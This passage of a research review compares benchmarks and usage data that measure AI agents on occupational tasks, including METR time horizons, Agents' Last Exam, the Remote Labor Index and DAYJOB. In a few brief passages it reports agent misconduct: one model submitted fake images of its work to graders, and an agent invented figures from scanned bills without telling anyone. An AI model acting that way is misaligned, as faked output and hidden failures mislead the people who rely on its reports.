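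The most likely explanation is that longer tasks gave METR's agents more to do, while the models in the MIT study had about the same amount to do every time. An agent that debugs a program for METR has to run it, interpret the error, change the code and run it again. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so small risks of error add up, as they do in JobBench's chains of criteria. In the MIT study, half-hour and 25-hour tasks alike had prompts of about 150 words and answers of 700 or fewer. A worker who says a market analysis takes 25 hours may be counting the days spent collecting figures and calling people, but the prompt already supplies whatever the model needs. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should have hurt long tasks most and made the curve steeper. That assumes raters expected a full 25-hour product, but they may well have accepted a good short answer to a short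 question.

Raising the threshold from 7 to 9 cuts the success rate by more than half, but the slope flattens slightly, from −0.27 to −0.21. Lenient ratings therefore probably explain little of the curve's flatness. Leniency could still flatten the curve if raters miss more errors in the answers to long tasks. This is plausible, because someone reading five answers to a 20-hour problem can't redo the work to check them. Changing the threshold doesn't test for this, because errors that raters miss don't lower the score.

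Human reviewers can be stricter than automatic checks. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. Code can pass every test and still be too messy for a colleague to use. Employers may be stricter still. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. So the 60 percent in the MIT study is probably higher than the share of answers those workers' managers would accept.

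Screening surely raised the MIT success rates, because GPT-4 had already removed tasks where it predicted AI would be of little use. Screening would also have flattened the curve if it removed more of the difficult long tasks than the difficult short ones. That may have happened when GPT-5 rejected instances that needed outside information, since long tasks need it more often. But METR also screens its tasks, requiring them to be self-contained and automatically checkable, and its curve is still steep.

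Mertens and colleagues suspect that the nature of the tasks matters more. Many of METR's tasks have one correct result, such as finding a particular bug, while theirs have many acceptable answers. A single mistake can make a program fail its tests, and a long program has more room for mistakes, but a report with one weak paragraph may still be usable. Strengths can therefore offset weaknesses in an overall rating, but not in an exact test.

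Vague criteria don't necessarily make a task easy, though. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The task had no single right answer, but the judges were specialists who would have had to use the evaluations, whereas workers in the MIT study had no such stake in the answers they rated. The models METR tested also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

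Evaluators could test these explanations by having software engineers rate the agents' work on METR's tasks without seeing the test results. If the ratings fell only slightly as tasks got longer, the grading method would explain most of the difference. If they fell steeply, the long chains of actions would be the more likely cause. Based on the evidence, I would expect a steep fall.

### Counting steps instead of hours

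Wang and colleagues, who mapped 43 agent benchmarks onto O\*NET, object to any use of human completion times because these depend on the person's skill as well as the task's difficulty.

This criticism is fair for individual horizons but weaker for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to include uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change how fast they improve.

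Wang and colleagues measure the size of a task in workflow steps. They take the record of an agent's clicks and commands, and software groups these into meaningful steps, which combine into larger ones. Editing the look of a presentation, for example, might consist of switching the color theme and adjusting the title fonts, which gives it a size of two. They then calculate the success rate $SR(k)$ for all pieces of work with $k$ steps and define

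$$\text{Autonomy} = \max\{k \mid SR(k) \ge H\}$$

where $H$ is the success rate that the user requires. Suppose $H$ is 80 percent, and an agent succeeds on 90 percent of two-step tasks, 85 percent of three-step tasks and 70 percent of anything longer. Its autonomy level is three. Someone who wants it to do a larger job should split the job up. In the researchers' example, an agent that can't reliably implement a whole reinforcement learning algorithm gets one part of it at a time.

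The formula can give odd results when success doesn't fall smoothly. If the same agent succeeded on 82 percent of six-step tasks, its autonomy level would be six, even though it fails too often on tasks of four and five steps. Wang and colleagues require statistical confidence that the agent meets the threshold, which guards against lucky results in small samples. It would be safer to also require the agent to meet the threshold at every size up to $k$.

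In the study, success in software engineering dropped sharply as the number of steps grew, which agrees with METR's findings. Agents were more autonomous in design work. They did best at self-contained mental work and at producing output, and had more trouble finding information and coordinating with others, even in simpler tasks. Outside computing, business and office work, few tasks had more than six steps, so the results provide little evidence about long projects in most occupations.

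Step counts are an imperfect measure because steps aren't equally hard. "Choose a research question" and "rename the file" could each be one step. To check the measure, the researchers had a language model compare tasks of neighboring sizes, and it rated the one with more steps as more complex in 82.6 percent of cases. The count also depends on the agent, since two agents can reach the same result through different steps, and one that gives up early leaves a shorter record.

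### Lengths for a list that has none

O\*NET doesn't record how many hours or steps its tasks take. Adding one number to each task statement wouldn't be enough, because the same statement can cover a simple lease, which may take an hour, and a patent application, which may take weeks. Estimates of how workers divide their week don't show task length either, because ten hours a week on phone calls could mean one long negotiation or sixty short conversations. Evaluators therefore have to measure or estimate the length of each instance they test.

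The most suitable measure for comparisons across a whole occupational list is the success rate at a stated quality, reported separately for short and long instances. It works for any kind of task and doesn't assume that longer tasks are harder. A time horizon does assume this, and it becomes misleading when success rates barely change with task length. In the MIT study, the increase from 60 to 70 percent success on 1.5-hour tasks is equivalent to a roughly 40-fold increase in the length of task that models complete at a fixed success rate. That is a doubling every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's trend even though success rose by only ten percentage points. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the change in success rates.

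The time horizon is more useful for software and AI research, where success clearly depends on task length and the ability to carry out long projects matters for safety. Even there, it applies only to tasks like the ones tested. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. At 80 percent success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam extrapolated the METR-style figures from a general index of AI capability. But a gap in that direction is to be expected, since METR itself warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work.

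Step counts are less suitable for comparing occupations, since evaluators can't count the steps until someone has done the task. They are more helpful for finding where an agent went wrong. If an agent fails a 15-hour assignment, the record of steps can show whether it misunderstood the request at the start or made one bad calculation near the end, and an employer would deal with those failures very differently.

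## Tests on long projects and on work with others

Two benchmarks test how agents handle long work more directly, by giving them projects that people have already finished. Agents' Last Exam, from June 2026, starts from O\*NET's occupational list and asks experts for past projects that fit each part of it. The Remote Labor Index starts from jobs that clients paid freelancers to do and uses no occupational list. By November 2026, the best agents fully succeeded on 46 percent of the public tasks in the first and 41 percent of the projects in the second. In both benchmarks the agent works alone, although most jobs involve other people.

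### From occupations to 55 subfields

To build Agents' Last Exam, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the O\*NET record for each of the 1,016 occupational titles. The model kept those that involve expert work done at a computer and resulting in a checkable product. Merging O\*NET's finer divisions left 117 SOC codes. The researchers grouped these by field, method and product into 51 subfields, and an occupation with separable kinds of work could go into more than one. Because the SOC dates from 2018, they added four subfields for newer kinds of work, drawing on the plans of US science agencies.

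The resulting 55 subfields describe kinds of product more than jobs. Robotics, for example, combines the work of mechanical, perception, controls and safety engineers, because all of it goes into the same machine. This grouping suits whole projects but loses the SOC's main advantage, a direct link to employment and wages, because a score for robotics doesn't belong to any one occupation.

Sun and colleagues also sorted 16 earlier benchmarks into their 55 subfields and found that none covered 13 of them. GDPval covers 16 subfields and the Remote Labor Index covers 14. Agents' Last Exam covers all 55 because its makers defined the subfields and then collected tasks for each one. Sun and colleagues matched the earlier benchmarks by their published categories rather than task by task, as Mercor did, so a subfield may count as covered because of one loosely related category.

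Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that it is a mistake to choose fields by share of GDP or from O\*NET, because the most capable models will matter most in a few areas. Their benchmark, GDPx, covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves, and leaves out government and real estate. This is sensible for tracking the most capable models, since an average over 55 subfields could hide a large jump in one of them. But a benchmark limited to fields that experts already expect to matter can't detect progress elsewhere. A broad benchmark with separate results for each subfield would show both large jumps in single subfields and progress in unexpected ones, if each subfield had enough tasks.

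### How a finished project becomes a test

More than 250 experts contributed to Agents' Last Exam, mostly by uploading projects that had taken them days or weeks. Each expert specifies the request, the input files, the software, the expected product and a way to check it. Engineers then build a virtual machine with the software installed and write a scoring program, and other experts review the reference solution. The collection has 1,490 task instances, 323 of which had not yet gone through quality control at publication. Only 150 are public, which limits how much developers can train their models on the test.

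Scoring usually has two stages. If the agent has to write instructions for a milling machine, a scoring program might first check that the cutting tool never hits anything it shouldn't, and only then measure how closely the finished surface matches the design. Any collision reduces the score to zero. A manufacturer would judge the work in much the same way. AI judges score only products that a program can't assess, such as video clips, by answering narrow yes-or-no questions.

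The need for automatic checks also affects which tasks the benchmark includes. Sun and colleagues exclude "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it has no checkable target, but they accept a task to rebuild an existing game because a program can compare the two versions. Rebuilding a game is real work, but the agent doesn't have to decide what would make a good one. A pass shows that an agent can reach a result an expert has already chosen, but clients often need help choosing the result.

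In the June results, the best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, fully passed 24.0 percent of the public tasks. (An early account of *Agents' Last Exam* gives 26.2 percent for the same agent.) It passed 38 percent of the easiest tier and none of the 38 tasks in the hardest, where no agent passed more than one. The researchers defined the hardest tier as tasks that most agents failed, which partly explains the near-zero results. The tier is more useful as a target for later models than as evidence of how much professional work agents cannot do. The researchers attributed about three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach.

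Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports newer results, from late November 2026, on a revised set of 122 public tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9 percent, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4 percent each and GPT-6 Astra with 42.6 percent. Only four tasks separate first place from fourth. Some of the improvement since June comes from the change of tasks. On the previous public set of 147 tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 38.2 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 34.2 percent in the same harnesses, according to the archived leaderboard of *Agents' Last Exam*. The new set therefore raised their scores by about five and eight points. It averages just over two tasks per subfield, with only two in law, which is too few to support separate results for most subfields.

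### Projects that clients paid for

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from the projects of freelancers on Upwork. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the index has 240 projects in 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, game development and video animation. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. Human graders compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

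A client paid for each of these projects, so the work is realistic. But the selection is biased toward design and media and away from the continuing duties of an employee, because people hire freelancers for work that they can describe in a brief and receive as a file.

The best automation rate was 2.5 percent in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's launch page *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in November, compared with about 21 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If that run included all 240 projects, the number of acceptable results rose from 6 to 99 in 13 months. The large lead over Opus 5.5 fits the view in Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Fable 5.2 is no better for most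 purposes but stands out on difficult, complex or long tasks.

The test setup, as well as better models, contributed to the rise. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that the harness for the July tests included a second agent that acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project and the other models $50, because Fable 5 costs more per unit of text. The larger budget may partly explain its lead over Opus 4.8, which reached 8.3 percent. Falling prices also allow more work on a fixed budget, and Fable 5.2 costs 20 percent less than its predecessor, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

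The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human graders with AI. The AI graders ranked the models in roughly the right order but overstated their automation rates, by a factor of almost 3 for GPT-5.5 and about 2.5 for Opus 4.8. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its 3D model, and a grader could discover this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape. AI graders may therefore be good enough for choosing between two AI models, but not for estimating how much work either can do.

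### Short requests and crowded folders

*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) contains 130 tasks in health care and finance built around requests from colleagues, which are usually less complete than a client's brief. The average request has 49 words in health care and 81 in finance, compared with 337 in GDPval's public tasks, and comes with 20 or more files, many of them irrelevant. A professional would need an average of about 14 hours for a health care task and 17 for a finance task.

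In one task, somebody asks whether there is any reason to hold a new client's first fund reports, which are due to go out that day. A screenshot shows one share price in South African cents, but someone entered it as rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. GPT-5.6 Sol recommended holding the reports because of two smaller pricing problems that together came to $132,000, but it missed the error of more than $25 million.

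A typical task has around 50 criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. The best model in September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 24.7 percent of attempts in health care and 23.9 percent in finance. Half of the 30 model configurations passed 0.6 percent or less of their attempts in health care.

XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks in which the agent operates ordinary software and websites, such as email, a bank's site or an expense system. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. At release, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6 percent and earned 54.8 percent of the partial credit. Snorkel AI now ranks Claude Opus 5 first, with 44.3 percent of tasks fully completed.

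### Whether the rankings agree

Two benchmarks that measure the same general ability should rank models similarly, even if their score levels differ. Three models from mid-2026 have scores on most of these tests. CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 complete review* gives their ratings on the version of GDPval that Artificial Analysis runs.

| Model | GDPval rating | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam | OSWorld 2.0 |
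|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1932 | 15.8% | 22.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1890 | 8.3% | 15.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1769 | 6.3% | 24.0% | 13.0% |

GPT-5.5 comes last on three of the four tests and first on Agents' Last Exam. Differences in harness don't fully explain this, because GPT-5.5 also beat Claude Opus 4.7 on Agents' Last Exam, by 21.1 to 15.1 percent, when both used the same harness. The way the models work may explain more. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 spent 78 percent of its effort on code, files and direct connections to software, while Opus 4.7 split its effort evenly between those and the visible interface. Agents' Last Exam suits GPT-5.5 because it lets an agent write a script instead of clicking through a program, whereas some of the information needed in OSWorld 2.0 appears only on the screen.

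Results for newer models also agree in some cases and differ in others. Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Fable 5 rank in that order both in DAYJOB and in the GDPval ratings that the software company Vellum reproduces from Anthropic. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are almost level on Agents' Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index, and close on DAYJOB's finance tasks. On its health care tasks, however, Opus 5.5 passes 24.7 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 11.6 percent. The other results would therefore be a poor guide for a hospital choosing between the two models.

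Among all DAYJOB models with at least one pass, the rankings in health care and finance agree closely, with a correlation of 0.82. Much of that agreement probably comes from including very strong and very weak models, which almost any test would rank correctly. Rankings are less dependable for models of similar ability, which are usually the ones an employer is choosing between. A model's score can also include another model's work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, so part of Fable 5's score may belong to the weaker model.

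### Why the levels differ

The same model can get very different scores on different benchmarks. Opus 5.5 passes about 43 percent of Agents' Last Exam, 24 percent of DAYJOB and 21 percent of the Remote Labor Index. Task length, messy inputs, strict grading and the date of the model all affect these scores, and several of these factors usually differ at once when benchmarks are compared.

Strict grading has the clearest effect, because researchers can regrade the same attempts by a looser rule. If Finley and colleagues accept attempts that meet at least 90 percent of the criteria, the pass rate of Opus 5.5 in health care rises from 24.7 to 62.4 percent. But strictness doesn't explain all the failures. If the agent's errors were independent and it passed a typical task a quarter of the time, it would meet about 97 percent of the criteria overall and miss more than a tenth of them in only about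 1 percent of attempts. It actually misses that many in 38 percent of attempts. Its errors are concentrated in certain tasks, where it has probably misunderstood something important.

The looser rule also has a problem, because DAYJOB weights all criteria equally. In the fund task, an agent could find the $25.7 million error but still advise releasing the reports too early. It would miss only one of 20 criteria and pass at 95 percent, even though a client might receive false accounts.

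Length has a less consistent effect. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of tasks that take people under 45 minutes, and no model completed any that take more than 163 minutes. But partial scores stayed high on those long tasks, so much of the drop may come from small errors adding up, since a task counts as complete only if everything is right. On the Remote Labor Index, where graders judge the whole result, 新智元 reports that the time a project took a person doesn't predict whether agents fail at it. An agent that can't judge movement well, for example, may struggle with a two-hour animation for the same reason it struggles with a 20-hour one.

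No one has yet cleanly estimated the effect of messy inputs. DAYJOB has shorter requests and more files than GDPval, but it also has longer tasks and different grading, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect. Mercor (2026) revised its APEX-Agents benchmark so that agents have to find some of the necessary information in emails and other files, but it changed its AI judge in the same revision, which confounds a before-and-after comparison. DAYJOB's published failures suggest that mess matters, because they mostly involve accepting a false premise or using a wrong figure in an otherwise sound analysis. Comparing results on the same tasks with and without a full briefing and only the relevant files would measure the effect.

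The model's release date can matter as much as any of these. On DAYJOB's health care tasks, Opus 5 passed 8.4 percent of attempts and its successor Opus 5.5 passed 24.7 percent, with the same tasks, harness and grading. The gap between GPT-5.4's 83 percent on GDPval and the 2.5 percent from the first Remote Labor Index can't be attributed to harder tasks alone, because the models were released several months apart.

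### What task statements omit about working together

O\*NET places 17 of its 41 general activities under the heading "Interacting with Others", including negotiating, coordinating other people's work and training others. But its task statements give little detail about how people work together. "Supervise legal assistants", for example, doesn't specify what the lawyer hands over, how long the lawyer waits for a draft, or what happens if the lawyer and an assistant change the same document. O\*NET also doesn't record what the parties to a negotiation want, which an evaluator needs to know to write a realistic test of one.

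Sun and colleagues had to describe such connections themselves. In their account of manufacturing, planners assign machines, programmers write the cutting instructions, controls engineers write the alarms and safety stops, and quality engineers decide how to inspect the part. If a feature of the part is outside its limits, the work may go back to an earlier stage. They used these descriptions to find suitable tasks and realistic inputs. The agent still works alone on one package of files, so the benchmark tests the work before and after a handoff better than it tests the handoff itself.

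DAYJOB goes a little further because its folders include messages from colleagues. In one finance task, a bank memo gives a borrowing rate of 3.25 percent, and a later chat message from the chief financial officer changes it to 5.25 percent. But agents are instructed not to ask for clarification, so a model can't get credit for sensibly checking with the officer. Almost none of the tests involve waiting. An agent gets up to five hours in Agents' Last Exam and six in DAYJOB, and no one becomes unavailable partway through.

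### Tests with simulated people

TheAgentCompany, a benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, simulates a small software company. Agents can use its websites to share files, manage projects and message colleagues played by AI models. An agent gets credit at several checkpoints during a task, so an evaluator can tell whether the agent failed to get information from a colleague or misused it afterwards.

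*OSWORLD 2.0* adds events that the agent doesn't start. In one task, the agent is filing a travel expense claim when a new email changes what it has to submit. It must also notice that some of the evidence is inconsistent and ask a simulated user about it. Agents often guessed instead of asking and missed messages that arrived while they were working. Some also damaged things that other people depend on, for example by publishing a project that still contained a secret access key. These failures are realistic, but only ten tasks change while the agent works, and only six require it to ask the user something. The simulated user also answers truthfully from a fixed set of facts, whereas a real colleague may be busy, mistaken or opposed to the request.

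Colleagues also remember earlier work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives an agent five linked assignments in one professional role, keeps the effects of its earlier actions, and unlocks each assignment only after the agent passes the one before. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7 percent of all assignments and completed all five in 23.3 percent of tasks. A constant 75 percent chance of passing each unlocked assignment would give nearly the same figures, 46 and 24 percent. The results therefore show no obvious sign that the agent improved with experience, although harder later assignments could have hidden any improvement.

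### The same steps by different means

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 people and four agents doing the same 16 tasks, some of which took place in TheAgentCompany's simulated office. They used O\*NET to choose skills common in 287 computer-based occupations, such as data analysis, writing and design. Software then matched the people's steps with the agents' steps.

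People and agents shared 83.0 percent of their steps and nearly always did them in the same order. The steps are broad, which makes this agreement less impressive. Almost anyone analyzing sales data, for example, will load it, clean it and make a chart. At the next level of detail, agents matched 34.9 percent of the steps taken by people who used programming tools and 7.1 percent of the steps taken by people who didn't. The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including logos and slides. An O\*NET statement would describe the work in the same words whether or not it was done by writing programs.

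The agents of 2025 were 88.3 percent faster than human workers on tasks that both completed, but their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower. In one case, an agent couldn't read scanned bills, so it invented plausible figures and put them in a spreadsheet without telling anyone. The success rates are out of date, since one of the agents used GPT-4o, but agents have continued to prefer writing programs to using graphical software. Sun and colleagues saw agents in 2026 avoid graphical software even when a task called for it.

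Agents' preference for formats that suit programs causes problems when work passes between agents and people. People wanted Word documents and slides, and converting between formats caused many failures. Dividing the work well could help a great deal. On one data task, an agent got stuck looking for files, but when a person collected them first, the agent did the analysis correctly, and the work took 68.7 percent less time than it took a person alone. One success doesn't establish how well such teams do in general, but an evaluator who tested only the agent working alone would have recorded a failure.

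### Coordination inside a team of agents

Teams made up mostly of agents have finished some very large projects. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The company Axiom Math reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its staff directed dozens of agents in a similar project on the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The agents took 24 days.

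Mathematical proofs are unusually easy to divide among agents. Each part has an exact statement, and a computer can check its proof. An agent can therefore use another agent's result without reading the proof or trusting the agent that wrote it. Most office work has no check this complete. Two agents preparing a merger could each write an internally consistent analysis but assume different interest rates, and the conflict might go unnoticed until a person read both.

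The Remote Labor Index harness is a small example of agents coordinating without an exact checker. It needed nothing like a human department, because one agent produced the work and another, acting as a demanding client, looked for faults. According to 新智元, the Center for AI Safety thinks this arrangement turned extra spending into better work. It is unclear how much the arrangement helped, because the center changed the models and the harness at the same time.

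Agent teams probably need some, but not all, of the coordination in human jobs. A law firm divides a case among several people partly because no single person has the time or knows every field of law. Copies of one AI model have the same knowledge and can work at the same time, so they can skip much of the training and explaining that people need. They still have to avoid overwriting one another's files, agree on which figures are current and find errors before they spread. Copies may be worse than people at finding one another's errors, since a reviewer built on the same model can easily share the mistaken assumption it is supposed to catch. Agents also still have to deal with clients, courts and suppliers, who have their own interests and information.

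A score based on O\*NET's task list can be wrong in either direction as a result. It may be too low if it counts supervising assistants as work that agents can't do, when an agent team would have no human assistants to supervise. It may be too high if the test supplied complete information for all the other tasks, when an employee would have had to get that information from someone. For AI research, the first error is more dangerous because agents could run most of a research project among themselves while still doing badly on tests of meetings and negotiation, and those low scores would falsely reassure a developer.

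Evaluators could measure how much worse a team of agents performs when it has to coordinate with others. They could give the team one project with all the files in one place, and a comparable project with the files and decision-making authority divided among several simulated colleagues. The difference in results would show how much the team's work depends on other people's cooperation, and a comparison with a single agent on the same budget would show whether using a team helps.

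## Predicted exposure compared with records of AI use

Even the largest tests of AI on occupational tasks leave out much of O\*NET. Two cheaper kinds of evidence can cover nearly all of it. Exposure scores predict which tasks AI could speed up, and usage records show which tasks people already do with AI. Neither measures how well an AI system does a task, and the two often differ. Medical secretaries, for example, use AI at little more than a quarter of the rate expected from their exposure.

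### How exposure scores work

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked raters whether access to a large language model would at least halve the time a person needs for a task, without making the result worse. A task gets the label E1 if the model alone would save that much time. It gets E2 if the saving would require extra software that someone could build around the model, and E0 if neither would be enough. An occupation then has three scores:

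$$\alpha = E_1, \qquad \beta = E_1 + 0.5\,E_2, \qquad \zeta = E_1 + E_2$$

Here $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the shares of the occupation's tasks labeled E1 and E2, with core tasks counted twice. If an occupation has ten tasks, all core, with two labeled E1 and four labeled E2, its scores are 20, 40 and 60 percent.

The researchers rated the activities that clearly need physical work. Contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI rated the others, and GPT-4 separately rated every task. The human raters mostly saw O\*NET's detailed activities without the occupations they belonged to. The activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both an online merchant emailing a confirmation and a casino cashier handing over money, so a single rating will be wrong for at least one of them.

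For 81 percent of tasks, people and GPT-4 agreed on whether the model alone would be enough. Both gave the E1 label to only about 15 percent of tasks, so they would have agreed about 75 percent of the time if they had picked those tasks at random. They agreed on whether a task was exposed at all 82 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. The $\zeta$ score is therefore much more dependable than $\alpha$.

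About 15 percent of tasks were exposed to the model alone, and 47 to 56 percent once the raters allowed for extra software. Most of the predicted effect thus depended on tools that people had yet to build or adopt. Eloundou and colleagues did not forecast when that would happen, and they did not run a model on the tasks to check the ratings. Even a correct rating would be weak evidence that a model could do the task on its own. A model could halve a lawyer's time on contracts by drafting them for the lawyer to correct, even if none of its drafts were safe to sign unread.

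### What the O\*NET Center's review recommends

O\*NET has no official AI scores. In a review for the O\*NET Center, *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) examined 19 studies of AI's effect on work, 16 of which used O\*NET data. They doubt that human raters are the best source of ratings, because people who know a job well often know too little about AI, and AI experts often know too little about the job. They propose 16 AI indices for O\*NET, most based on ratings by several language models that the program would rerun regularly.

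Most of the indices come in pairs, one for automation, where AI acts without human approval, and one for augmentation, where it assists a person who remains responsible. Exposure scores combine the two, so separate indices would be clearly better for studying autonomy. Some indices would rate a whole occupation at once, since adding up task ratings can miss how tasks depend on one another. Others would cover helpful behavior outside the formal job, such as volunteering to mentor new staff. Putka and colleagues expect AI to affect this behavior much less than it affects tasks, and suspect that earlier studies overstated AI's effect on jobs by leaving this behavior out. O\*NET has no list of such behavior, so language models would have to write one.

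The review recommends checking whether the models agree with one another, with earlier indices and with experts. None of the 16 indices involves giving an AI system the work and grading the result. Agreement among the models would be weak evidence of accuracy if they all made the same error about what AI can do. The MIT worker ratings of AI answers to thousands of O\*NET tasks would allow a better check.

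Regular updates to exposure scores would help people track change over time, as long as they could tell a change in AI from a change in the rater. This is a practical problem. A study cited by Bick and colleagues in their survey of AI use found that newer models give notably different scores when they apply the method of Eloundou and colleagues.

### What workers report

That survey, which Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) describe in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, covered nearly 14,000 US workers in four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important detailed activities that O\*NET lists for their occupation, then marked the ones they do and the ones that generative AI regularly helps with.

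By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI at work. Bick and colleagues call its use "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use it, but in fewer than 3 percent of activities, more than half of the people who do the activity use AI for it.

The scores of Eloundou and colleagues explain between 5 and 50 percent of the variation in AI use across occupations, and between 7 and 44 percent across activities. The $\alpha$ score explains the least, as one would expect from the poor agreement between its raters, and $\zeta$ explains the most. But even $\zeta$ explains only about 3 percent of the variation in whether a particular worker uses AI for a particular activity. The identity of the activity explains 11 percent, and adding the identity of the worker raises this to 44 percent.

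Age, sex, race and education account for little of the difference between workers. Experience seems to matter more. People who had used AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more activities than newer users (the average was 4.7 activities per worker). Some of this gap may exist because enthusiastic people start earlier, but two further tests suggest that people who learn to use AI for one thing go on to use it for others.

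To find where exposure and use diverge, Bick and colleagues fitted a line that predicts use from $\zeta$. The line predicts that 61 percent of medical secretaries use AI, but only 16.8 percent do. Use is also far below the prediction in many other clerical jobs, perhaps because they involve confidential records and fixed procedures. Among construction equipment operators, 61 percent use AI, compared with a predicted 20 percent. That result may be unreliable, because the comparison includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents.

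The survey also misses AI use that people don't notice, such as automatic writing suggestions. "Helps" can mean anything from suggesting a synonym to writing the whole report.

### Sorting conversations into tasks

AI companies can directly observe how people use their models. For its Economic Index, Anthropic samples conversations with Claude, matches each one to an O\*NET task, and links the task to the occupation whose workers usually do it. An occupation's "observed exposure" is the share of its tasks that people already do with Claude. Since the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) has also had Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each conversation, including how much autonomy the user gave it and whether it succeeded. Claude judges success from the transcript, so a wrong answer that satisfied the user could count as a success.

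Bick and colleagues argue that this kind of matching puts too many conversations under generic activities. An O\*NET task usually combines an activity with a purpose, but the text of a conversation often shows only the activity. If an economics professor asks for help with data for a research project, the correct O\*NET task is researching a topic in the professor's field. A classifier without information about the user's job may instead file the conversation under analyzing data to find trends, which O\*NET doesn't list for economics professors.

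The same thing seems to happen on a large scale. In OpenAI's data, 15 percent of ChatGPT messages fall under editing written materials, an activity that O\*NET lists for the occupations of only 2.4 percent of workers. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) classified 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot in *Working with AI*, and 23 percent of use fell under gathering information. The ten largest activities account for 46 to 61 percent of use in the three companies' data, compared with 22 percent in the survey. The companies' results also differ widely from one another, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.38.

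Even perfect matching would not turn shares of conversations into rates of use. In the notation of Bick and colleagues, the share of conversations about task $t$ is

$$c_t = \frac{\omega_t\, a_t\, n_t}{C}$$

where $\omega_t$ is the task's share of all work, $a_t$ the share of workers who use AI for it, $n_t$ the number of conversations needed each time, and $C$ the total number of conversations. Suppose two tasks are equally common and a fifth of workers use AI for each. If one takes ten conversations and the other takes one, the first will look ten times as important.

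This criticism is convincing, but the survey is biased in the other direction. A lawyer who uses AI only to polish emails can choose only from ten listed activities, which may not include editing, so the questionnaire spreads use across specialized activities. Bick and colleagues also used Anthropic's data from March 2025, which are much older than their survey.

Knowing the user's job helps. In *Work at the Frontier*, a July 2026 report, OpenAI matched messages to O\*NET's detailed activities and compared them with the senders' stated occupations. Researchers could instead sort conversations by activity alone, using a list such as Hua and colleagues' 18 activities, and make no claim about occupations.

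In its newest edition, from June, Anthropic (2026) linked the survey answers of about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for things other than management. The classifier may also have labeled a manager's budget as accounting and a memo as editing. The published figures aren't enough to separate these explanations.

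### Instructions that people write for agents

A single conversation may be an experiment that the user never repeats. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, looked for stronger evidence of delegation in skill files, which contain instructions that an agent can reuse for a certain kind of work. They started with 3.8 million files from public GitHub repositories. They excluded duplicates, files they couldn't retrieve, files unrelated to work and others that didn't suit the analysis, which left about 888,000.

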